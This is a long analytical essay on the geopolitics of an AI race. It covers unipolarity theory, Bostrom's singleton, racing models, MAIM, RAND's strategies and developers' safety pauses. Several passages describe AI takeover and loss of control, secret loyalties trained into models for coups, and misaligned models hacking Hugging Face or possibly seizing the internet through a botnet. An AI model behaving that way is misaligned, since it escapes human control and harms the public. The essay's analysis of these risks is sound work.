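Nuno Monteiro's explanation is that weaker states lose their protectors. During the Cold War, a small country in a dispute with one superpower could turn to the other, and the dispute became one between the superpowers. Under unipolarity, a small country has nobody to turn to and can't be sure what the leading state intends. It may try to build stronger weapons, or seize something in the hope that the leader won't object. If the leader does object, war can follow, even when the leader only wants to keep things as they are. A leader that wants to change the world in its favour will fight such wars too. If the leader withdraws instead, other states, including major powers, may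 start fighting each other. Monteiro couldn't test this prediction about withdrawal because the United States had mostly stayed engaged, and he thought the unipolar period was too short for a systematic test of the theory.

His percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. With two superpowers, a year in which only one was fighting counts as half a year of war. If they were never both at war in the same year, at least one was fighting in 14 of the 44 years of the bipolar period, or 32%. The figure for the unipolar period is still almost twice as high, but 11 of its 13 years of war come from the war in Afghanistan.

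Wohlforth (2012) called the percentages "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He conceded that his theory had left out wars involving minor powers, and that peace among the major powers depended partly on the leading state's decision to protect important regions. But he said that by almost any other measure, such as the number of wars or a person's chance of dying in one, the period was the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century. Nuclear weapons, trade and the spread of democracy may explain some of that peace, so we can't attribute all of it to unipolarity.

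Wohlforth is largely describing the leader's relations with powerful states, which stopped fighting it, and Monteiro its relations with weak states, several of which it fought. For AI, it matters a great deal which group China would belong to. Monteiro counts every other nuclear-armed state as a major power, because it can deter even the leader, and everyone else as a minor power. A strategic monopoly would remove that distinction, because China, along with Russia, Britain and France, would lose the ability to deter the leader that has kept it out of the second group.

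In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro took this further, arguing that nuclear weapons let a unipolar world last because a state that can protect itself doesn't need to match the leader's forces. It can concentrate on economic growth, provided that the leader doesn't try to stop that growth. If he is right, rivals tolerated American superiority partly because it left their deterrents alone. The most ambitious form of AI dominance would undermine those deterrents, removing one of the conditions that made the precedent peaceful.

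### What happened to the gap

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, generally expected other states to resist the American lead. Kenneth Waltz predicted in the 1990s that new great powers would soon emerge. Christopher Layne argued in 2006 that the unipolar period was ending and that resistance was already visible. In his account, some states were obstructing American policy through diplomacy, and China was building the economy and technology it would need to compete militarily later.

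The gap has narrowed. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about 11% the size of America's in 1999 and about 64% in 2024. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimates that the United States spent roughly 13 times as much as China on its armed forces in 1999 and about three times as much in 2024.

Scholars disagree about whether this has ended unipolarity. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2016 that China was above the other major powers but far below the United States. They expected its rise to be slow because modern weapons are so complex that it is now harder to turn a large economy into a large military advantage. *Unipolarity is not over yet* (2024) compares advanced military capabilities and finds that the United States has lost some of its share but is still far ahead. In a reply published by the Cato Institute, Joshua Shifrinson calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past".

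Lind (2024) gives the most useful standard for judging AI leads because she asks how strong a country must be to compete with the leader at all. She found that many of the states historians count as great powers between 1820 and 1990 had only a quarter or a third of the leader's GDP. The Soviet Union kept up the Cold War for decades with at most about 44% of American GDP. By her measures, China is already a superpower and the world is bipolar. A country can evidently be a dangerous rival long before it catches up, so an American AI lead would have to be very large to end the competition.

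Wohlforth expected that no state would be able to challenge the United States "for many decades". If Jennifer Lind is right, China was able to after about two. The realists were right that a challenger would appear, but China became one mostly through economic growth rather than the alliances that balancing theory emphasises.

The United States helped China grow by trading with it, investing in it and supporting its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Pentagon officials had drafted a strategy in 1992 for preventing any global rival from emerging, but the government dropped that language after the draft leaked and caused an outcry. The leader therefore let its most capable rival grow during the peaceful unipolar period, whereas a government that wanted a permanent AI lead would have to prevent its rivals from growing.

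### How the United States got there

Wohlforth, Brooks and Monteiro all describe a lead that already exists. Monteiro says so explicitly, and he treats the leader's advantage as fixed, leaving out how a unipolar world ends and how the leader might extend its power. How a country gets such a lead without a war matters more for the argument about a national AGI project.

The United States gained unipolarity because its rival collapsed. "Two states measured up in 1990. One is gone", Wohlforth wrote, in a passage that Monteiro quotes. The Soviet leadership could not have saved itself by attacking American laboratories or factories, because the causes of the collapse were domestic, so s in the strike condition was close to zero. Moscow also kept thousands of nuclear warheads, so losing its position didn't leave it defenceless. An American bid for superintelligence would differ on both points,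 since China could try to disrupt the data centres and might expect to lose its deterrent if that attempt failed.

Brooks and Wohlforth note that coalitions have several times stopped a country from becoming dominant, but that none has ever brought down an established leader. They meant this as a reason to expect American primacy to last, but it also gives rivals a reason to act early. If resistance has only ever worked before the lead is complete, a government that sees a bid for dominance coming should resist before then, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to do.

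Power-transition theory deals with such changes. A. F. K. Organski introduced it in 1958 and tested it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). They agree with Wohlforth that a large gap in power keeps the peace, and they think major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state and begins to overtake it. Measuring power by national output, they found that the leading contenders fought each other only when one was overtaking another, and then in only five of ten cases. The sample is small, and Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama got noticeably different results in 1988 when they repeated the study with a broader measure of power.

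Many scholars now apply the theory to the United States and China. Lind cites a long line of work linking shifts in the balance of power to crises and wars. Layne's introduction to H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* mentions warnings that the two countries are already in a transition that could lead to war.

Organski and Kugler's theory would treat a Chinese breakthrough that carried China past the United States as the dangerous case. An American breakthrough would widen the existing gap, and the theory implies that the world should be safer once the breakthrough was complete. The danger before then comes from Fearon's commitment problem, because China would be about to lose its bargaining power. China has also spent decades catching up, and its leaders might find a sudden reversal harder to accept than a weakness they had always lived with. A supporter of dominance can consistently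 believe that a unipolar AI world would be stable and that trying to create one would be extremely dangerous.

### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought a more extreme version of unipolarity into thinking about AI. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It could leave people almost entirely free and enforce only a few basic rules.

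In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder dominate the world completely. A decisive strategic advantage is a capability, and a singleton is one possible result of using it. A state could have the advantage and decline to use it, or the world could form a singleton by agreement without anyone having it.

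A singleton could solve problems that separate states can't. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and keep one country from using a new technology to take most of the world's resources. It could also slow down work on a risky technology without a rival carrying on. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that civilisation would eventually form a singleton.

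Amodei's coalition and Aschenbrenner's bargain with China are meant to end the race more gently, by getting the losers to accept a deal. If the losers refused, the winner would have to let them continue or stop them by force. Bostrom writes that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to keep others from catching up. This would prevent the kind of catching up that eroded American primacy, but the world would no longer be unipolar. Monteiro distinguishes a unipolar world, in which other states still have considerable freedom, from one in which the leader controls how all of them behave towards each other, and he says his theory doesn't apply to the second. Wohlforth's evidence doesn't cover it either, because the United States never had that much control. The period after 1991 can therefore support hopes for a large but limited American lead much better than hopes for a singleton.

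AI could also produce a world with two leaders. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), describes AI as bipolar at present: as of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's measured performance in AI computing clusters and China had 15%. He warns that if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, countries such as India, Japan and South Korea might never catch up. Even then, China and the United States could both remain ahead and still be racing each other.

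Bostrom did not recommend seizing the position. He warned that creating a singleton could be costly and risky, especially if one nation tried to do it by force while its opponents still had significant power. He added that trying to prevent one could also be dangerous. These warnings cover the main risks of a dominance strategy and of MAIM, though he wrote them two decades before either took its present form.

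### Abuse at home, and no way back

A government strong enough to end the international AI race would also have great power over its own country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use advanced AI to take over even an established democracy. The group would need fewer soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. It could also train a secret loyalty into a model that the government later relied on, or have exclusive access to the best systems for planning, hacking and designing weapons. A centralised project makes exclusive access easier because it puts the most capable models in one place.

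The group could also come from outside government. Adam Segal warns that companies with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. He sees no stable balance yet between the companies and the state. In a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, even while American forces were using its model in operations in Iran. The danger from companies might be a reason for the state to take control, though this use of state power might be a reason against it.

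Defenders of an American lead can fairly answer that a world of competing states already has plenty of tyranny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any government has a 10% chance of becoming tyrannical. The chance that at least one of four equal and independent powers does so is about 34%, compared with 10% for a singleton. The expected share of humanity living under tyranny is 10% in both worlds.

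With four powers, the chance that all of them fail is one in 10,000, so there is nearly always at least one that has not failed. Bostrom points out that people can then emigrate from a failing state, other states can overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies can inspire reform. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other states to make these remedies possible. He also thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge.

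American power after 1991 was always subject to such limits. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan killed thousands of Americans and cost trillions of dollars, and voters grew tired of them. Monteiro expects such losses and spending to push a unipolar leader towards withdrawal, and Wohlforth hoped that an "Iraq syndrome" would make the United States more cautious. Automated forces would weaken this check, because voters would have less reason to object to a war that killed no American soldiers and cost taxpayers little.

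Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it, so that some would survive if others failed. But whoever had the power to do this could also end that variety.

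## Loss of control: does a lead make AI safer?

A singleton could preserve a variety of societies only if people still controlled the AI behind it. The chance that they lose control is r in the strike condition. Hendrycks and colleagues count this risk as a reason to sabotage even a well-meaning project. Supporters of a national project answer that a large lead would make an accident less likely. If they are right, the risk of losing control gives China less reason to fear a project that is far ahead than a close race.

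### The lead as a safety margin

Suppose a developer 12 months ahead of its rivals builds a system it isn't sure it can control. It can stop for most of a year to test and repair the system and still finish first, which is what Aschenbrenner means by spending the lead on safety. If its nearest rival were only a week behind, it would lose the race by pausing for a month.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but says developers now need to slow down enough to proceed safely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also thinks the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz criticises much of the essay but agrees with him on this point.

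The value of a pause depends on what researchers can do with it. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that matter. He compared studying safety on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. AI could also speed up safety research. At ten times today's pace, a three-month pause would allow as much research as two and a half years does now. But the developer would have to rely on AI systems that it did not yet know it could trust.

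Gaining the lead also leaves less time for safety research. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". Suppose dangerous systems would arrive in six years without a race and in three years with one. A winner that then paused for its full 12-month lead would have four years to prepare, two fewer than without a race.

### How the size of the lead affects caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this problem in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of capability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The more safety the winner has given up, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster for everyone. The model also includes "enmity", a measure of how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at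 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by cutting safety and would think the risk worth taking. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would reduce that to 40%. The model therefore supports both the argument for a safety margin and reassuring the rival.

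The risk depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table shows the average chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Extra teams make a close race more likely. It is dangerous for teams to know their positions because a team that can see the race is close knows exactly what it would gain by cutting safety. A team that doesn't know its position has less reason to cut safety, since a small cut changes the result only if the race is close.

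This finding is a problem for MAIM, whose supporters want states to open their projects to inspection. But inspections are meant to help states agree to stop, and the teams in the model cannot make such an agreement. The result about the number of teams somewhat supports merging American laboratories, though a merger that led China to build a larger project could cancel the benefit.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), points out that the model leaves out why teams invest in the race. The model takes the lead as given, so it shows why a leader with a large lead can be careful without losing the race, but not whether a country should speed up to get such a lead.

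### The Manhattan Trap: contradiction or trade-off?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing assumes that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. These same assumptions, in their view, imply that a race is extremely dangerous. A decisive advantage would give rivals a reason to attack, and it would make losing control of AI both worse and more likely.

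Loss of control would be worse because an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its builder's. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene in time. A sudden jump would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones might not work on a much more capable system. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over other countries.

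Katzke and Futerman's argument about China is the most direct challenge to the safety margin. They think the United States could race without a serious risk of war in only three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but they think this is unlikely to work. Or China might prefer racing to attacking because it expects to have a good chance of winning, but that requires a close race, which leaves no margin for safety.

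Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal American models, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

Even so, someone can consistently hold both beliefs and still want to race. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. The United States regards a Chinese superintelligence as just as bad as losing control, so it should build. But if building also carried, say, a 15% chance of a ruinous war, the combined risk would be 23.5%, and holding back would be better.

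The choice is a trade-off between two risks, because a decisive advantage makes both an accident and losing to China worse. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they can't show that racing is always the greater risk.

The challenge to the safety margin comes closer to exposing a contradiction. A supporter can answer that China doesn't yet seem alarmed, and that the United States should build its lead now in case China starts racing later. This is possible, but the United States would use its margin just before superintelligence, when China would have the clearest evidence of the danger. A long pause would also give China more time to attack, unless the United States could convince it that the pause was real and the project would stay under control.

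### What safety research needs besides time

*Against racing to AGI* makes the more practical objection that a race weakens a developer's ability to stop or slow development when tests show that it is about to become unsafe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ability "capability restraint", a term they borrow. Much safety research depends on it, because the research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals so that developers know when to stop. The results are of little use to a developer that can't risk slowing down. A race also leaves less time to study each generation of models, because the next one arrives sooner.

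A large lead could restore some capability restraint, but technical research addresses only part of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe:

- an AI with the wrong goals takes over;
- people misuse an obedient AI to dominate others;
- a country starts a preventive war;
- repeated disruptions wear society down until it collapses;
- competition leads people to hand over power to AI little by little.

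If each of the five risks had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Solving the first completely would only reduce this to about 19%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an obedient AI could help with the others. But these other risks also require laws, treaties and public debate, which are hard to complete in a pause of a few months.

They also doubt that a very fast intelligence explosion would let anyone dominate the world. It could produce a huge lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and then no government would have the advantage. A lead may therefore offer the least safety in the circumstances where it is likely to be largest. In the strike condition, some developments that raise p, the chance of dominance, also raise r.

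Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are only somewhat more favourable to MAIM. They expect sabotage to delay dangerous AI but not to stop it, because researchers can keep improving algorithms and chips even when data centres are attacked. Eventually a project might not need a large data centre.

They also suggest that a long standoff could make AI itself more dangerous. States would want systems that could watch and outmanoeuvre their rivals, and training AI to do this might encourage it to seek power. They note that states would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much MAIM would add to this danger. The extra time would also help safety research. Overall, they are uncertain whether MAIM would lower r, and they put more hope in international agreements.

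### When holding back is the better choice

Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts this label for a nuclear arms race but not for AI. Katzke and Futerman instead call the AI race a "trust dilemma", in which each side wants to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

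The table shows what one state gains in each outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the payoffs in the middle column to people who want to race. In the last column, they revise those payoffs to account for the dangers and the doubts about dominance.

| Outcome for a state | *The Manhattan Trap* | View of those who want to race | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
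| Both hold back | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so verification could prevent a race even if it were far from perfect. With the second set, the state should always race.

The third set favours restraint less than it seems to, because a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. If the rival holds back, the state does equally well either way, and if the rival races, the state does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters, and they expect cooperation to bring extra benefits. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state should hold back when it is more than 50% confident that its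 rival will too.

Abraham and colleagues show how the same two countries could face either kind of game. Each chooses between careful and accelerated development, and exactly one of them builds AGI. In their model, both countries have a reason to stay careful, as long as the other does, if

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c**

- A is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country.
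- x is the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one.
- c is the harm to both countries if either accelerates.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, a gain worth 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. Both countries accelerate if c is 10, but if c is 30, mutual caution becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither country can do better by changing course alone.

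But mutual acceleration is an equilibrium too, however large c is. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the harm, and the other would only lower its own chance of winning by staying careful. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls this a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Each country will therefore stay careful only if it recognises the danger and expects the other to be careful too.

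In a second version, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. They also earn something along the way, for example from ordinary AI products. If p is now the chance that nobody builds AGI in a given round, mutual caution is an equilibrium when careful development earns more per round than accelerating alone, by at least the following amount:

**((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)**

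When c is 10, the last part is 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, careful development has to earn only about 1.6 more, but if the chance is 50%, it has to earn 14 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, which is when a safety margin is supposed to be most useful. Careful development might not earn more at all, since AI companies have so far made money by releasing better models quickly.

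The condition for mutual caution is easier to meet if the countries can watch each other and punish cheating by accelerating permanently. When AGI is unlikely in any one round, each country only needs to be better off under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration. Punishing cheating requires reliable verification, since a country can't respond to acceleration it doesn't notice.

The countries in this model are equally strong, so the model doesn't directly test the value of a lead. But a variation suggests that a lead might make caution easier for the leader without doing the same for its rival. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both countries were careful and 95% of the time if it alone accelerated. It would gain only 12 by accelerating, so a smaller danger would be enough to keep it careful. If the rival could raise its own chances from 20% to 45% by accelerating, it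 would gain 20.

Root is more pessimistic about repeated play. His basic game ends in mutual sabotage, and in his models both repeated play and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs make the competition worse. But he agrees with Abraham and colleagues that shared dangers can give both sides a reason to cooperate.

### How much of a lead developers spend on safety

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 are a small test of whether a leading developer will slow down voluntarily. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted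 time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that measure, six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

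The effect on AI progress is probably much smaller, because Anthropic's other research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The group expects a larger delay from another of Anthropic's commitments, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If Anthropic continued this throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

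Amodei has proposed that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. That is about a third of the shorter delay that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

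These estimates depend on one group's model of how AI research will speed up, and even a little extra time could be valuable if Anthropic used it well. But they show that a developer can easily announce a long delay to one part of its work without slowing its overall work by much.

Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks it will probably require an agreement with China. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help a great deal, the present lead could cover part of the time needed, but only if the United States used nearly all of that lead to slow down.

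A national project might be able to give up more of its lead than Anthropic can, because Anthropic's closest competitors are other American companies, while a single national project would have to worry only about foreign ones. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down on their own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together. A national project would remove some of the pressure on companies but could add to the pressure on countries.

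A developer can also promise resources for safety and then use them for something else. OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that OpenAI didn't keep this promise. The company disbanded the team in 2024. A government project could also be tempted to divert resources from safety, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice if it did.

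There may be little time left to settle these questions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

OpenAI's models did little economic damage when they hacked Hugging Face, but Amodei thinks a more capable group of models with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a developer that uses its lead to build a more capable model will need better safeguards first.

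## Strategies between mutual threat and dominance

MAIM and a national AGI project both assume that superintelligence could arrive quickly and give its owner decisive power. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, published in September 2026, argues that too much is still unknown to settle on one approach. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the paper recommends that the United States spend money now to keep several strategies available.

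### RAND's seven strategies

RAND sorts the strategies into three groups. Coexistence strategies are based on the assumption that people can live with very advanced AI. Denial strategies aim to prevent such AI or, failing that, to survive it. Acceleration is based on the view that holding AI back is more dangerous than building it.

| Family | Strategy | What the United States does |
|---|---|---|
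| Coexistence | Dominance | Leads AI development and suppresses other countries' programmes |
| Coexistence | Co-Development | Leads a consortium, including China, that builds safe superintelligence with pooled computing power and shared governance |
| Coexistence | Preparedness | Coordinates informally through voluntary commitments, phased releases, outside testing and incident reports, and prepares to recover from accidents |
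| Denial | Moratorium | Seeks a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds |
| Denial | Deterrence | Halts its own frontier work above set thresholds and prevents or destroys foreign programmes |
| Denial | Continuity of Society | Builds scattered, self-sustaining settlements that could survive AI-enabled threats if everything else failed |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Relies on markets, competition and rapid improvement to make AI safer along the way |

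Dominance and a consortium that includes China both end with people living alongside superintelligence, though the two strategies look very different. A supporter of dominance therefore has to believe that the United States can control the superintelligence it builds, as well as outpace and suppress its rivals.

Clark thinks current American policy mostly fits acceleration, whereas Lohn sees it as dominance. The difference depends on how much weight one gives export controls, which suppress Chinese AI somewhat but fall far short of what RAND means by Dominance.

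RAND had tried a similar exercise a year earlier. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) surveyed existing AI strategies and offered six archetypes of their own. They thought the White House's AI Action Plan left the United States without a comprehensive national strategy, and they proposed "no-regret" steps, worth taking whichever strategy the country later chose.

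### Five things nobody knows yet

In RAND's account, the best choice depends on five uncertainties.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is seriously dangerous AI close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for speed is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and using it becomes more attractive | Restrain it, suppress it or protect civilisation in some other way |
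| Can countries cooperate to hold back? | Cooperative strategies become available | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may make sense if the United States can stay ahead | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can controls on technology suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Others can carry on without fear of being stopped |

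Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. In Root's extended model, shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could make cooperation possible. Game theory alone can't show whether the two governments will hold back, because that depends on how much they fear those dangers.

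Supporters of dominance need Chinese programmes to be easy to suppress and American ones to be hard to suppress. American control over chip supplies gives them some reason to expect this difference, but it does little to protect American laboratories from hackers or insiders.

### How RAND's Deterrence differs from MAIM

MAIM would let American companies keep improving their models as long as they don't start an intelligence recursion. RAND's Deterrence requires the United States to halt all its frontier development above the thresholds, even if no rival is near them.

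Enforcement also differs. Under MAIM, rival states threaten each other. RAND's version resembles a moratorium that the United States enforces on its own authority, restraining itself and using "the full toolkit of national power" against everyone else.

An American halt would remove much of China's reason to attack. In the strike condition, both p and r would fall, because the United States would no longer be building the system that China feared. But the country would keep its chips and researchers, and a later president could restart the work. China would have to trust American restraint while facing American threats against its laboratories.

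Jacob Stokes's plan to consider strikes on Chinese data centres is closer to RAND's Dominance, because he doesn't ask American laboratories to stop. RAND's Deterrence applies the same limit to both countries, which makes it easier to defend as a safety measure.

If a rival were about to reach a strategic monopoly, the policy would be to destroy its programme. No other strategy on RAND's list gives as clear an answer, but an attack would risk nuclear retaliation, the same danger that makes MAIM's threats hard to believe. The halt would also give a hidden Chinese project time to catch up. If American developers stopped seven months ahead, a project working at its usual speed would draw level in seven months and could then pull ahead unopposed. The United States would have to find the project quickly or abandon the halt.

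### Keeping options open

RAND recommends "Freedom of Action" instead of any of the seven. This strategy aims to preserve both the country's ability to secure a geopolitical advantage and humanity's ability to survive with some say over its future. Committing early could be disastrous if the government turned out to be wrong about the five questions.

Preparing for both acceleration and a moratorium can be better than committing to either now, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is an even chance that dangerous AI is close. Acceleration is worth 100 if the danger is distant and nothing if it is close. A moratorium is worth 40 if the danger is distant and 60 if it is close. Either policy is worth 50 on average. If the government prepared for both and chose once it knew whether the danger was close, it would get 80 on average, or 70 after subtracting 10 for the preparation.

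That gain depends on learning the answer in time. If danger is close but the warning comes too late to arrange a moratorium, the government gets nothing and has still paid for the preparations. Waiting is worse than committing now if the chance of a late warning is above two-thirds. A government that expected a sudden intelligence recursion might reasonably put the chance that high.

Freedom of Action would require a lot of work before any crisis. The government would need to know what the most advanced AI systems can do, at home and abroad, and who has the computing power to run them. It would need regulators who understand the technology and ways to verify agreements. RAND also wants investment in AI safety, an overhaul of the national security agencies, preparation for economic disruption, and "break-glass" plans for emergencies. Some of this work would serve several strategies. For instance,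 the technology for verifying a moratorium would also help a consortium with China check that its members comply.

Clark thinks this would be expensive. He compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which develops AI, so his criticism comes from inside the industry.

Parts of the plan build on earlier RAND work. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) called for an ecosystem in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and for a global security architecture stable enough to make that ecosystem possible. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai repeated the emphasis on "agency and optionality" and said the paper offered new insights at a moment of impasse in global governance. One commentary is little evidence of what Beijing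 thinks, but language about preserving human choice seems to be better received abroad than language about dominance.

RAND proposes that the US government prepare emergency plans in case a rival comes close to a monopoly, and choose among them based on what it has learned by then. The rival would not know in advance which plan the United States would use, which might make it cautious or lead it to expect Washington to hesitate.

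Preparing for one option can also undermine another. If the Pentagon prepares to destroy Chinese data centres to keep Deterrence possible, Chinese officials have less reason to join a consortium. If the United States builds a large enough lead to keep Dominance possible, China may treat that as a bid for monopoly, even though Washington hasn't decided to make one. A state pursuing Freedom of Action therefore needs to set priorities, especially among preparations that a rival can see.

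### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

In nuclear strategy, a force "rides out" an attack if it survives and can still respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster whichever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

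They reject the idea that an all-out sprint is the safe choice. The unsigned *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), a blog's review of the strategy, lists the assumptions they think a sprint relies on: the United States gets AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't launch preventive attacks, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each assumption had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. In practice, the assumptions are connected. For example, quick benefits would make a lasting advantage more likely but would also give rivals more reason to attack.

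Rideout keeps the dominance strategy's goal of a strong AI industry that can withstand attack. Its supporters share the concern behind MAIM that fear of a rival's breakthrough could start a war, but they would harden and disperse the data centres that Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave exposed.

According to the blog's review, Frelinger and Mueller propose a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for threatening military uses, and a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures. The review objects that they criticise MAIM for relying on intelligence about a rival's progress but rely on such intelligence themselves. The objection is only partly fair. Mistakes are much less dangerous under Rideout, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary defence instead of an attack on a nuclear power. A new drone or sensor is also easier to recognise than the moment a laboratory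 reaches AGI.

The review also doubts that the strategy would be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest, since spare capacity and extra protection take money and engineers away from development. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) partly answers this objection by measuring success as what a country gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that handles failures well can come out ahead of one with better models. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Both arguments are more convincing if the competition lasts many years.

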